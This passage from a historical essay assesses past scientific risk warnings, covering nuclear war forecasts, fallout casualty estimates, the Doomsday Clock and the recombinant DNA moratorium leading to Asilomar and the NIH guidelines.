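Snow based the prediction on statistics. If enough countries have enough bombs, he argued, some will eventually explode "through accident, or folly, or madness". With a constant risk *p* each year, the chance of at least one explosion in *n* years is

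$$1-(1-p)^n$$

The cumulative chance does approach certainty as the years go by, but getting there could take decades or millennia. For it to reach 99% within ten years, the annual risk would have to be about 37%, and Snow offered no evidence for a risk that high.

His defenders could point out that the forecast was conditional. Snow got part of the agreement he wanted in 1963, when the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop all nuclear tests except those underground. But underground testing continued, the superpowers' arsenals kept growing, and China had its bomb by 1964.

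From 1960 to the end of 1970, no nuclear weapon exploded in war or by accident. The closest events were two crashes of American bombers carrying hydrogen bombs, in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968. Conventional explosives in some of the bombs went off, but there was no nuclear explosion. A forecast of 100% for something that does not happen gets a Brier score of 1, the worst possible. Schelling recalled that nobody in 1960 seemed to find the forecast extravagant.

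### The advice against the hydrogen bomb

The scientists' advice on the hydrogen bomb was more careful. After the Soviet test of 1949, the Atomic Energy Commission asked its General Advisory Committee, chaired by Oppenheimer, whether the United States should rush to build one. On 30 October, all eight members present advised against it.

Their report gave one of the few explicit probabilities in this history, a "better than even chance" that an energetic programme would produce the weapon within five years. The United States exploded its first large hydrogen device three years later, in November 1952, so the forecast was good. They were partly lucky, because the design they had in mind did not work and the 1951 breakthrough came from a different one.

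The members based their advice mainly on morality and politics. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and Conant, wrote that the bomb might become "a weapon of genocide" and hoped the United States could set limits on war by example. Fermi and Rabi called it an evil thing "considered in any light" and wanted to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. In January 1950, Truman ordered the work to go ahead.

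American restraint would probably not have moved Stalin. Von Hippel (2022) notes in *The Long-Term Global Health Burden from Nuclear Weapon Test Explosions* that the Soviet hydrogen bomb programme had recruited the physicist Andrei Sakharov in 1948, more than a year before the Americans met to discuss whether to build a hydrogen bomb. Sakharov wrote in his memoirs that Soviet leaders would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness.

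But the six expected the large American stock of atomic bombs to deter the Russians from using a hydrogen bomb if they built one anyway, so their argument did not rely on Soviet goodwill. The argument was reasonable. The Soviet test of 1953 got most of its energy from fission, and the Soviet Union did not have a true hydrogen bomb until 1955, so the United States would have had some time to reconsider.

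### Casualties from nuclear tests

By the late 1950s, hydrogen bomb tests were spreading radioactive material around the world. Teller argued that more testing would lead to "virtually clean weapons", which would produce almost no fallout. The Soviet physicist O. I. Leipunskii replied that even a pure fusion bomb would release huge numbers of neutrons, which would turn nitrogen in the air into radioactive carbon-14. Carbon-14 has a half-life of about 5,700 years, and people take it in with their food.

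Sakharov, who was still designing hydrogen bombs, used this argument to estimate the number of victims. Sakharov (1958), in *Radioactive Carbon from Nuclear Explosions and Nonthreshold Biological Effects*, went through the calculation for one megaton:

1. The carbon-14 would give the average person a total dose of 7.5 × 10<sup>-4</sup> roentgens, an older unit of radiation. (A hundred roentgens are roughly one sievert, the modern unit.)
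2. The world's population over the next few thousand years would average 30 billion.
3. Each roentgen would cause a hereditary disease in one person in 10,000. Multiplying the three numbers gives about 2,200 cases.
4. Cancer and other effects would triple this, to about 6,600.
5. Radioactive strontium and caesium would add half as much again, for a total of about 10,000.

He thought countries had already tested about 50 megatons, so he put the eventual toll at 500,000 and could not rule out a million. The actual total was about 95 megatons by the end of 1957.

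The American chemist Linus Pauling published a similar estimate a few months later. He expected carbon-14 from 30 megatons of tests to cause 55,000 births of children with serious physical or mental defects, 170,000 stillbirths and 425,000 deaths of embryos and newborn babies.

Atmospheric tests eventually reached about 440 megatons, the last of them in China in 1980. Von Hippel scaled up Sakharov's figure for carbon-14 to that total. He then made a new estimate, multiplying a United Nations committee's figure for the world's total dose by the cancer risk in a 2006 report from the US National Academies:

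| | Sakharov, 1958 | Later official figures |
|---|---|---|
| Future world population | 30 billion | 10 billion |
| Risk of cancer per sievert | 1–2% | 5–20% |
| Risk of hereditary disease per sievert | 1% | 0.3–0.47% |
| Serious health effects from carbon-14 in all tests | 3 million | 1.3–5.2 million |

Sakharov's total is in the middle of the modern range partly because his errors cancelled out. He assumed too large a population and too low a cancer risk, and he overestimated hereditary disease. Scaled to all tests, his hereditary figure comes to nearly a million cases, while the official numbers imply roughly 80,000 to 120,000. Pauling's 55,000 children become about 800,000 on the same scale. The categories don't match exactly, but both estimates seem several times too high. The National Academies found no demonstrable hereditary harm in the best-studied group, the children of Hiroshima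 and Nagasaki survivors.

These totals all assume that the risk from radiation is proportional to the dose, even at very small doses. If very small doses do less harm than that assumption implies, the true number could be much lower. Nobody will be able to count the victims, because the extra cancers will occur over thousands of years among far more cancers with other causes. Von Hippel also points out that carbon dioxide from fossil fuels has diluted the carbon-14, an effect that neither Sakharov nor the United Nations took into account.

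Doses near the test sites were far higher than the world average. Burkart reports that on several occasions external radiation doses exceeded one gray, about a sixth of the dose that Sakharov treated as lethal.

The scientists who warned about fallout did well, because the mechanism they described was real and their estimates were reasonable at the time. Teller, who wrote a chapter called "The Fallout Scare" in his 1962 book *The Legacy of Hiroshima*, was right that the risk to any one person was tiny, but he wrongly suggested that bombs would soon produce almost no fallout.

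Sakharov's warning had no immediate effect. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, said he would be "a jellyfish" if he listened to people like Sakharov, and in 1961 and 1962 the superpowers tested another 264 megatons. By Sakharov's rule, those tests will eventually harm about 2.6 million people. When talks on a test ban stalled over inspections, Sakharov urged his government to accept a ban that left out underground tests, and this time it took his advice. The 1963 treaty followed the Cuban missile crisis and years of public protest, so the scientists do not deserve all the credit. But if they brought it forward by even a year, they probably prevented a great deal of harm.

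### What eighty years without nuclear war show

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. If the chance of such use had been the same every year, the probability of getting through 80 years without it would be

$$(1-p)^{80}$$

where *p* is the annual risk.

| Annual risk | Chance of 80 years without nuclear war |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% |
| 1% | 45% |
| 2% | 20% |
| 5% | 1.7% |
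| 10% | 0.02% |

The record is strong evidence against an annual risk of nuclear war as high as 10%. Someone who began by giving equal credence to 1%, 5% and 10% should now be about 96% confident in the 1% estimate and give almost no credence to 10%. But the record hardly distinguishes 0.1% from 1%, and the difference is important because at 1% a year, a nuclear war within 80 years is slightly more likely than not.

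So the record counts against Snow much more than against Bethe. Someone who said in 1946 that nuclear war would probably happen within a lifetime may have judged the odds about right, with war avoided by luck, but someone who expected it within ten years was almost certainly overconfident.

Near misses complicate the calculation. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, President Kennedy reportedly put the odds of war at "between one in three and even". In September 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided that a satellite warning of American missiles was false and reported it as a malfunction. Historians could count crises instead of years. If there were ten serious crises and each had a 5% chance of ending in nuclear war, the chance of surviving them all was 60%. If each had a 20% chance, it was 11%. Ten events are weaker evidence than a count of years, and historians disagree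 about which events belong on the list. A correctly dismissed false alarm may show how close the world came to war, or that the safeguards worked.

The risk also cannot have been constant. Suppose it was 30% in 1962 and 0.5% in each of the other 79 years. The chance of no nuclear war would then be

$$0.7 \times 0.995^{79} \approx 0.47$$

which is almost the same as for a steady 1%. The two histories would look identical from the outside, but they suggest quite different risks for next year. A long quiet period does not show that the danger is low now, and Glaser reports that the number of nuclear weapons in the world is rising again for the first time since the Cold War. The observer selection effect is less of a problem here than for atmospheric ignition, because most nuclear wars would leave people to record them.

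### Did the warnings help?

The scientists' warnings may also have helped prevent the war they predicted. Schelling argues that nuclear weapons have not been used in war since 1945 in large part because of a taboo, a shared feeling that they are different from all other weapons, whatever their size.

*One World or None* warned that leaders might see atomic bombs as merely bigger bombs, and in the 1950s some American leaders tried to treat them that way. John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, said in October 1953 that "somehow or other we must manage to remove the taboo". A few weeks later Eisenhower approved a policy under which nuclear weapons would be "as available for use as other munitions". But in 1964 President Johnson said there was "no such thing as a conventional nuclear weapon".

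The scientists told the public from 1945 on that the bomb was unlike other weapons, which probably helped create the taboo against using it. Their influence is hard to separate from the effect of Hiroshima itself, pressure from allies and fear caused by the 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis. Schelling leaves open whether the taboo came from careful design or luck.

The scientists had called for a world government as the only solution, but governments rejected it and still avoided war. Even if the warnings made leaders more careful, the scientists were wrong about how much had to change.

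Deterrence theorists argue instead that the bomb itself prevented war between the great powers, because neither side could attack without expecting to be destroyed. The federation partly concedes this in its review, which says the scientists imagined deterrence to be "much less certain and powerful" than it seems to have been.

Schelling, who helped develop the theory, did not think that fear alone was enough. In a paper first published in 1960, Schelling (2005) called for rivals to cooperate on military measures that would make war less likely or less violent, even if they could not agree to disarm. He later described both sides' heavy spending on non-nuclear forces in Europe in the 1960s as arms control without a treaty. The Soviet Union officially denied that a war there could stay non-nuclear, but it bought aircraft that would have been useless in a nuclear one. When the physicists of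 1946 presented the choice as one world or none, they overlooked such arrangements.

The taboo explains some cases better than deterrence does. The United States did not use nuclear weapons in Vietnam, and neither did the Soviet Union in Afghanistan or Britain in the Falklands, although none of their opponents there had a bomb to retaliate with. Deterrence theorists also face the same statistical problem as everyone else, because 80 years without nuclear weapons being used are quite likely even if deterrence has a 1% chance of failing each year. Schelling himself called the record a stunning achievement or, if not that, "stunning good fortune".

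### The Doomsday Clock

The Bulletin's Doomsday Clock is the best-known legacy of the scientists' movement. It first appeared on the magazine's cover in June 1947, set at seven minutes to midnight, where midnight stands for catastrophe. The artist, Martyl Langsdorf, chose that position largely because it looked right on the page. After the Soviet test of 1949, the Bulletin moved the hands to three minutes to midnight. It moved them to two minutes in 1953, after the first hydrogen bomb tests, and to 17 minutes in 1991, as the Cold War ended. In January 2026 a panel of experts set the clock at 85 seconds to midnight, the closest it has ever been.

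The Doomsday Clock's setting is not a probability, because the Bulletin defines neither the event nor the period it covers. It also gives no rule for turning minutes into odds, so nobody can say how much more dangerous two minutes to midnight is than four. Since 2007 the panel has considered climate change as well as nuclear war, and it now also considers biological threats and AI, so recent settings do not measure the same thing as the early ones.

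The clock is also a poor record of risk. It stayed at seven minutes to midnight throughout the Cuban missile crisis, which was over before the Bulletin could react. Taken literally, its current setting would mean that the world is in much more danger now than in October 1962, which is hard to believe, at least of nuclear war. In the early 1980s, when the clock stood at four minutes, Humphry (1982) quoted it alongside the diplomat George Kennan's comparison of the nuclear powers to lemmings heading for the sea. The clock works better as an image like Kennan's than as a forecast. If the Bulletin also published its panel's probability of a nuclear attack in the coming year, others could eventually check those forecasts against what happened.

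## Recombinant DNA: from a cancelled experiment to Asilomar, 1971–75

Most of the atomic scientists warned the public only after the bomb had destroyed two cities. Molecular biologists warned about recombinant DNA before it had harmed anyone, and paused some of their own experiments while they worked out how dangerous it was.

### How to join DNA from two organisms

DNA stores genetic information in the order of four chemical units called bases. It normally has two strands, and each base on one strand pairs with a particular partner on the other. By early 1973, Stanley Cohen of Stanford University and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, could join pieces of DNA and grow the result in bacteria. Cohen (2013), in *DNA cloning*, describes the method:

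1. They cut the DNA with an enzyme called EcoRI, which recognises one particular sequence of six bases. By chance, that sequence should turn up about once in every 4<sup>6</sup>, or 4,096, bases. Each cut leaves a short single-stranded tail.
2. They mixed the fragments. EcoRI leaves matching tails on DNA from any species, so a piece from a frog can pair with a piece from a bacterium. Another enzyme, ligase, seals the join.
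3. One of the fragments came from a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that copies itself inside a bacterium. They treated *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium, with calcium chloride so that some of the cells would take in the new rings.
4. They grew the bacteria on an antibiotic. The plasmid carried a gene for resistance, so only cells that had taken it in survived, and each survivor grew into a colony of identical cells.

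In good conditions *E. coli* can divide every 20 minutes, so one cell can become about a billion in ten hours, each with its own copy of the foreign DNA. This made the method useful, but a dangerous gene could multiply just as quickly.

### Berg's experiment and Pollack's telephone call

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had planned a more laborious version in 1971. He wanted to know whether SV40, a monkey virus, could carry a bacterial gene into animal cells. His team would join SV40 DNA to DNA from a phage, a virus that infects bacteria. The phage DNA contained some *E. coli* genes and could copy itself inside *E. coli*. Berg's graduate student Janet Mertz wondered whether the bacteria would copy the SV40 DNA too.

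Mertz described the plan during a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist there, telephoned Berg on 28 June 1971 to object, according to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991). (Fredrickson directed the National Institutes of Health, or NIH, the main American funder of medical research, from 1975 to 1981.) SV40 causes tumours in hamsters and can make human cells in a dish look like tumour cells. Pollack feared that *E. coli* carrying its genes might settle in people's intestines and give them cancer. He later called the situation a "pre-Hiroshima condition".

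SV40 had contaminated some batches of polio vaccine in the 1950s, so many people had already received it by accident. By 1973 researchers had seen no change in cancer rates among several million recipients. That was only partly reassuring, because cancers can take decades to appear and nobody had yet been exposed to the virus's genes inside a bacterium that might go on copying them in the gut.

Berg was annoyed at first, but he asked colleagues for their opinions and in the autumn told his team to postpone putting the hybrid DNA into *E. coli*. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* claims that he had never planned to put it into bacteria. That is probably wrong, since Cohen cites Berg and Mertz's own later writing as the source for the plan. The experiment might have failed anyway, because joining the DNA at the site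 Berg's team used breaks a gene the phage DNA needs to copy itself in bacteria, but neither Berg nor Pollack could have known this in 1971.

Other biologists were less willing to hold back. In August 1971 Andrew Lewis, a young virologist at the NIH, gave a talk about natural hybrids of SV40 and a respiratory virus. James Watson, co-discoverer of DNA's structure and director of Cold Spring Harbor, complained that Lewis had not shared the hybrids and listed ways to force him to do so. Lewis sent samples the next month. He also persuaded the NIH to ask recipients to sign an agreement about precautions, but Fredrickson says a number of them did not keep to it.

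Berg and Pollack helped organise a January 1973 meeting on tumour viruses at the Asilomar conference centre in California. The hundred or so scientists who attended found no evidence that any known virus had caused cancer in people. Francis Black of Yale argued that controlling cancer might be worth five or ten deaths. Watson replied that he could not accept this so easily, because the victims might have no connection with the research.

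### The Gordon Conference and the Singer–Söll letter

Until then, few laboratories could have done Berg's experiment. In June 1973 Boyer described his results with Cohen at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, a small annual meeting in New Hampshire. One listener said that they could now join any DNAs they wanted.

Two younger researchers asked the chairs, Maxine Singer of the NIH and Dieter Söll of Yale, to make time to discuss the hazards. On the last morning, after about half an hour, the participants still there voted overwhelmingly to write to the National Academy of Sciences, and a smaller majority voted to publish the letter. In it, Singer and Söll warned that scientists might create hybrid plasmids or viruses "with biological activity of unpredictable nature", and asked the academy to set up a committee.

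Cohen and Boyer's first results involved only DNA from *E. coli* plasmids, and many biologists thought that natural barriers might prevent genes from surviving in an unrelated species. Within months, Cohen and his colleagues showed that *E. coli* could use a penicillin-resistance gene from *Staphylococcus* and copy DNA from a frog. These results made the concern at the Gordon Conference look more reasonable, but they did not show that any of the new bacteria would be dangerous.

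### The Berg letter and the moratorium

The academy asked Berg to lead the committee. He and six colleagues, including Watson, met at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on 17 April 1974. Most of them worked on cancer viruses. The next day, Cohen found out that they had invited nobody who worked on plasmids. According to one history that Fredrickson cites, Cohen threatened to write a letter of his own. Berg then asked Cohen, Boyer and two other Stanford scientists to sign the committee's letter.

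In July 1974 Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment until someone had assessed the hazards or found ways to contain them:

- making plasmids that could give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxin genes they did not already have, or new combinations of resistance to medically useful antibiotics
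- joining DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself, which would have included Berg's own experiment

They asked colleagues only to weigh carefully any plans to put other animal DNA into bacteria, because many animal cells contain sequences resembling those of tumour viruses. They also asked the NIH to set up an advisory committee and called for an international meeting early in 1975.

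Berg and colleagues wrote that their concern rested on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk", since there were few experimental data. They also acknowledged that the pause would delay, and might end, some worthwhile research. They argued that *E. coli* lives in people and exchanges genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease, so new DNA might spread widely with effects nobody could predict.

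As far as anyone knows, every laboratory observed the moratorium, even though it was voluntary and some researchers had ignored Lewis's signed agreements. It probably helped that the request was public, applied to everyone, covered only some experiments and was due for review within months. The French government's research agency also used its grants to impose similar limits.

The press and public took the warning more literally than the scientists who wrote it did. That May, newspapers had written mostly about the possible benefits. Cohen recalls that the coverage changed abruptly after the academy's press conference, because people assumed that if the researchers were worried, the danger must be terrible. He had signed the letter, but came to think that pausing research to guard against hypothetical hazards had made those hazards look likely.

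### Who came to Asilomar

The international meeting took place at Asilomar from 24 to 27 February 1975. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, records 155 participants: 83 from American institutions, 51 from abroad and 21 from the news media. The organizers had invited people who were doing or planning the experiments and experts who could help assess the hazards. Reporters had to agree not to publish anything until the meeting ended.

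Nearly all the scientists were insiders in DNA research, but few knew much about epidemics. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who knew the subject well, asked the plasmid panel's members to raise their hands if they had handled organisms that could cause epidemic disease. They admitted, rather sheepishly, that they had too little experience. Anderson and another British scientist, William Smith, presented evidence that K-12, the laboratory strain of *E. coli*, was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria. The panel had also considered how unlikely K-12 was to become dangerous, but Fredrickson thinks the debate moved too quickly for people to absorb such points.

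This weakens the meeting's authority on risk. Molecular biologists were the best judges of what they could make, but it was up to ecologists and specialists in infectious disease to judge whether a new bacterium would survive outdoors, infect people and spread. The organisers partly conceded this afterwards, when they wrote that molecular biologists do not generally do such research and would have to collaborate with people who did.

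### Matching experiments to containment

The meeting's main idea was to match the precautions to the estimated risk. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, argued for biological containment, the use of bacteria and plasmids too weak to survive outside the laboratory. One group of phage researchers worked late that night and had a design for a safer phage by morning.

The organisers set out the full scheme in the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, which they published in June:

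| Level | Main laboratory precautions | Bacteria and carriers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection | Ordinary | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature |
| Low | No sucking liquid into pipettes by mouth, cabinets for work that makes fine droplets | Existing ones, until safer ones are ready | Joining DNA from bacteria that do not normally exchange genes |
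| Moderate | Gloves, filters, air pressure low enough to stop air flowing out | Clearly less able to multiply outside | Putting DNA from animal viruses, mammals or birds into bacteria |
| High | Air locks, showers on leaving, treatment of air and waste | Rigorously tested and confined to the laboratory | Adding genes that could make a dangerous organism worse |

The Asilomar summary statement recommended putting off three kinds of experiment altogether: cloning DNA from highly dangerous organisms, cloning toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of bacteria that could make a harmful product.

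A rough calculation shows why the volume matters. A dense culture has about a billion bacteria per millilitre, so ten litres hold 10<sup>13</sup>. Suppose one in a million escapes and one in a million of those can survive outside. On average, ten bacteria would escape and survive. For a ten-millilitre tube, the average would be 0.01, or about a 1% chance of even one. Multiplying the two probabilities is valid only if the physical and biological barriers fail independently, and in 1975 nobody had tested the weakened strains.

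Under this scheme, Berg could have done the experiment he cancelled in 1971 if he had used a moderate-risk laboratory and weakened bacteria. The rule was close to what Lewis had wanted. He was the only member of the animal-virus panel who refused to sign its first report, because the report would have let most work go ahead before safer carriers existed. The panel later agreed to require both physical and biological containment for such experiments.

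### The lawyers and the final vote

On the third evening a panel of lawyers told the scientists that the public was paying for the research and would insist on a say in it. Roger Dworkin, a law professor who had asked Berg for a chance to speak, explained that if the research hurt someone, a court could find a scientist negligent, or hold a laboratory liable even if it had been careful. He added that the US secretary of labor might end up with final authority over the rules. Many participants later said that his talk had frightened them into agreeing on something the next day.

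The organisers stayed up that night writing a provisional statement. Berg hoped to avoid a formal ballot on every paragraph, but the participants wanted to vote. They overwhelmingly supported Brenner's proposal to end the pause and proceed with safeguards, then argued until lunch about which experiments needed which precautions. When Berg called a final vote on the whole statement, only four or five people raised their hands against it.

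Watson, Joshua Lederberg and Cohen were among them. Watson had signed the call for a moratorium, but now wanted to end it without the strict categories that the plasmid panel proposed. Singer asked him what had changed in six months. Lederberg, a Nobel laureate in genetics, feared that the recommendations would harden into law. Cohen protested that he couldn't support a statement without seeing its final wording. The other known opponents were Waclaw Szybalski and Philippe Kourilsky, both phage researchers.

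The vote exaggerates how much people agreed. Anderson thought the participants were "a bunch of innocents abroad", yet he voted in favour because he had not had time to think through the issues. In *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), Boyer calls the week a nightmare and Cohen recalls colleagues being afraid to disagree. Both objected to the outcome, so they had reason to remember the atmosphere at its worst. Even so, a show of hands minutes before the deadline was a poor test of opinion, though it does show that most of the scientists were willing to accept some restrictions on their own work.

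### What the organisers left out

David Baltimore, one of the organisers, announced at the start that the meeting would not discuss biological weapons or the genetic engineering of humans. He thought engineering humans raised questions of values and politics that would confuse the technical discussion. Berg later told Grace that the participants felt they had no control over germ warfare, and that it seemed better to deal with the immediate problem than to take on every ethical question about future medicine.

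Baltimore had worried about military uses of biology for years, so the exclusion does not show that he thought the danger was small. One of the working groups recommended an international treaty to ban military uses. The historian Sheldon Krimsky criticised the meeting for concentrating on experiments the participants wanted to do and neglecting commercial uses and misuse. The narrow agenda probably made agreement possible in three and a half days. But the participants assessed only accidents, and even a perfect laboratory safety record would not settle whether people were right to fear deliberate harm.

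### Public safety or freedom from regulation?

Participants and critics have suggested that the scientists mainly wanted to keep others from regulating them, and there is some evidence for this. Baltimore warned the meeting that if it could not agree, there was nobody else to turn to. Fredrickson writes that after the lawyers spoke, the scientists resolved to unite and show that they could finish what they had started. Nine biologists from the activist group Science for the People had sent an open letter asking for the moratorium to continue until the public could take part in the decision, but the meeting never formally discussed the letter. Krimsky suspects that the organisers declined to publish one panel's objections at length because open disagreement might have encouraged outsiders to take control.

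Concern for safety explains the earlier steps better than a wish to avoid regulation does. No government was threatening to regulate gene splicing when Berg postponed his experiment, or when the Gordon Conference voted to publish its letter, and publicity was more likely to bring regulation than to prevent it. By 1975 the alarm was public, and both motives mostly favored strict rules, which could protect people and reassure legislators.

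They would have conflicted if the evidence had called for a long halt. Grace doubts that the meeting would have stopped much of the field over a shared sense of moderate danger, without strong evidence. Self-interest also affected how scientists saw particular experiments. Berg, Watson and Singer noticed that people tended to think their own work was safe but other people's might not be. Pollack admitted he would probably have explained away his worries if they had threatened his own research.

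### A warning without probabilities

Neither the Berg letter nor the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* contains a numerical probability of harm. In the statement, the organisers called early risk estimates "intuitive" and wrote that accurate estimates were difficult "because of our ignorance of the probability" that the dangers would appear. They added that later research might show many of the hazards to be less serious or less likely than they suspected.

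The Stanford biologist Allan Campbell came closest to giving an estimate when he considered what might happen if scientists gave bacteria new genes for taking nitrogen from the air. In Krimsky's summary, Campbell saw an "extremely minute chance" of a catastrophe so large that a few thousand extra cancer deaths seemed less important. "Extremely minute" could mean one in ten thousand or one in a billion.

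The organisers gave no numerical probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for them or tell whether they were well calibrated. Grace points out that they did not necessarily think the odds of danger were above 50%. They may have thought a disaster was very unlikely but that the risk still justified a seven-month delay. The four containment levels don't help much, because they rank experiments by risk without measuring how much riskier one level is than the next.

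The organisers had good reason not to give a figure. For Berg's bacteria to cause cancer, they would have had to escape, settle in someone's gut, keep the viral DNA, pass it to human cells and turn those cells cancerous. If each of the five steps had a 50% chance once the previous ones had happened, the overall risk would be about 3%. If each had a 10% chance, it would be one in 100,000. In 1975 scientists had little evidence for choosing between these guesses, so a single number would have looked more precise than their knowledge allowed.

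They could still have published a range, or said which step they thought least likely. Cohen's account of the press coverage suggests that readers who saw no probability assumed a high one. Without an estimate, later critics and defenders could also attribute almost any degree of fear to the scientists of 1975. Within a few years, researchers were testing several of the five steps directly.

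## Were the recombinant DNA fears justified? Tests and rules after 1975

When the Asilomar meeting ended, scientists had little evidence on any of the five steps by which Berg's bacteria might have harmed people, from escaping the laboratory to turning human cells cancerous. Over the next four years, researchers tested most of these steps, while the National Institutes of Health (NIH) wrote strict rules and then began to relax them. The results were largely reassuring, but critics say the NIH wanted reassurance and chose tests that were likely to provide it.

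### The guidelines of 1976

An NIH committee adopted the Asilomar statement as interim rules the day after the meeting ended, and the agency issued its own guidelines in June 1976. Talbot's official 1983 account, *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, describes four levels of physical containment, much like those in the Asilomar statement. The levels ran from P1, an ordinary hospital laboratory that grows bacteria from patients, to P4, where scientists worked through gloves fixed into airtight cabinets.

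The guidelines also set three levels of biological containment. EK1 meant K-12, the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli*, with approved plasmids or phages. For EK2 and EK3, scientists had to weaken the bacteria further and send data to the NIH on how well the bacteria survived. The EK2 standard allowed no more than one cell in 100 million to preserve the foreign DNA under conditions like those outside the laboratory. A ten-millilitre culture has about 10 billion bacteria, so if someone had poured one down a sink, at most about 100 bacteria should have been able to pass the DNA on.

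Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, built the first strain to meet this standard and named it χ1776 for the American bicentennial. It needed nutrients that are scarce outside the laboratory, and bile killed it. But the Harvard geneticist George Church later told Grace that he and others had gone back to some of the early disabled strains and found that they could survive by feeding on the contents of broken wild *E. coli*, which are common in guts and sewers. So if recombinant bacteria did no harm in the 1970s, the weakened strains are probably only part of the reason.

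### The Cambridge hearings

In the summer of 1976, Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called public hearings on Harvard's plan to build a P3 laboratory. The city council asked Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to halt all P3 and P4 work for six months while a review board studied the risks. According to Talbot, none of the board's members had known anything about recombinant DNA. They included a nurse, a social worker, an engineer and a former mayor who owned a heating-oil business.

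The board heard more than 75 hours of testimony. In January 1977 it recommended letting the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines with a few extra restrictions, and the council agreed the next month. The members depended on scientists for their facts, so their verdict is weak evidence about the size of the risk. But they had no research careers to protect and still accepted roughly the same compromise as the biologists, which counts against the suspicion that only self-interest could have led anyone to it.

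Activist scientists drew a different lesson from such hearings. Science for the People's *Dealing With Experts* argued that open disagreement among experts had fed public scepticism, and asked how ordinary people could take control of science policy. Congress seemed likely to act for a time, and members introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, but none reached the floor of either house. Several towns and two states, New York and Maryland, made the NIH guidelines compulsory on their own.

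### Could the bacteria survive and spread?

The first evidence was on the second step, settling in the gut. In 1975 Anderson and Smith, the British bacteriologists who had spoken at Asilomar, published studies in which people swallowed K-12. It usually disappeared within about a week. In June 1977 specialists in gut infections met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to review what they knew about the strain. They heard that researchers had tried and failed to make K-12 cause disease by giving it genes from *Shigella*, which causes dysentery. Talbot describes a consensus that K-12 is harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA cannot turn it into a pathogen.

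The Falmouth meeting had the expertise that Asilomar lacked, and its conclusion about K-12 has held up. But the meeting did not settle whether K-12 might pass a plasmid to tougher strains already living in the gut. Richard Goldstein, a microbiologist who attended, wrote to the NIH afterwards that the participants had not agreed that such transfer was unlikely. The NIH was justified in worrying less about K-12 itself, but official summaries overstated how much the participants had agreed on.

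There was also a theoretical reason to expect recombinant bacteria to die out. Grace reports the argument of Bernard Davis, a Harvard microbiologist, that natural selection should work against them, because carrying foreign DNA costs a cell energy and rarely helps it. Suppose a recombinant strain leaves 10% fewer descendants than its rivals in each generation. After 100 generations its numbers relative to theirs will have fallen by a factor of

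$$0.9^{100} \approx 0.00003$$

or to about one in 38,000 of the starting ratio. When researchers grew recombinant bacteria alongside their unmodified parents, the parents did generally win. But the argument fails for any gene that helps the bacterium. A gene for antibiotic resistance is an advantage wherever people use the antibiotic, which is why the Berg letter had singled out such genes.

Biologists were also changing their minds about how unnatural the experiments were. In *The Manipulation of Genes* (1975), Cohen wrote that gene transfer between species had played some part in bacterial evolution but had apparently not been widespread, because common bacteria had kept their characteristics so well. In 1977 he and Annie Chang reported that EcoRI, the enzyme used for gene splicing, could cut DNA and help recombine it inside living *E. coli*. He presented this as evidence that what the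 laboratories were doing already happened in nature.

Cohen was not neutral. His oral history, *Science, Biotechnology, and Recombinant DNA* (2009), also covers his lobbying in Washington against laws to control the research. Later work still supported his general point. Berg told Grace that biologists now know cells and microbes take up foreign DNA all the time.

This discovery is less reassuring than its supporters made it sound. If bacteria have been picking up stray DNA for billions of years, most simple combinations have probably occurred already without disaster, so the new organisms were less novel than people had feared. But easy exchange between species also makes a harmful gene more likely to spread if it escapes. Natural gene transfer has spread antibiotic resistance through the world's hospitals, causing a great many deaths.

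### The Rowe–Martin experiments

The fourth step, from bacteria to animal cells, was the hardest to judge by argument. Two NIH virologists, William Rowe and Malcolm Martin, tested it with polyoma, a virus that infects mice and can cause tumours in rodents. Polyoma resembles SV40, the virus in Berg's cancelled experiment. Very little of it is enough to infect a mouse, so it provided a sensitive test of whether a tumour virus could get out of *E. coli* and still infect an animal. The team worked in a P4 laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, and published two papers in *Science* in March 1979.

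Researchers cloned the DNA of polyoma virus in *E. coli*, using plasmids in one set of experiments and a phage in the other, and gave the resulting material to mice by mouth and by injection. None of the plasmid constructs caused an infection. Only phage DNA that carried two copies of the viral genome end to end could infect mice, and it was at least ten million times less infectious than the virus itself.

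The shape of the viral DNA explains the difference. Polyoma's DNA is a closed ring, and the experimenters had to cut it open to splice it into a plasmid or phage. A single copy then has foreign DNA at both ends and cannot easily close again. When two copies are joined end to end, a mouse cell can recombine their matching sequences and release one complete ring, which behaves like ordinary viral DNA.

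Despite the factor of ten million, a large enough injection could still infect a mouse, because a millionth of a gram of phage DNA contains about 20 billion molecules. Cloned DNA from a tumour virus could therefore become active again in an animal, as Pollack had feared in 1971, but only with an unusual construct and extremely inefficiently. Handling such DNA was far less risky than handling the virus itself, which laboratories had been doing for years with much less fuss.

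### Did the NIH design the test to reassure?

The historian Susan Wright has made the most detailed case against the official account. Her essay *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy* (Wright, 2016), which dates from the 1990s, traces how the United States and Britain imposed controls and then dropped them. She argues that they settled the issue under pressure from interests including governments, multinational companies, genetic engineering firms and scientists, not by solving the technical problems.

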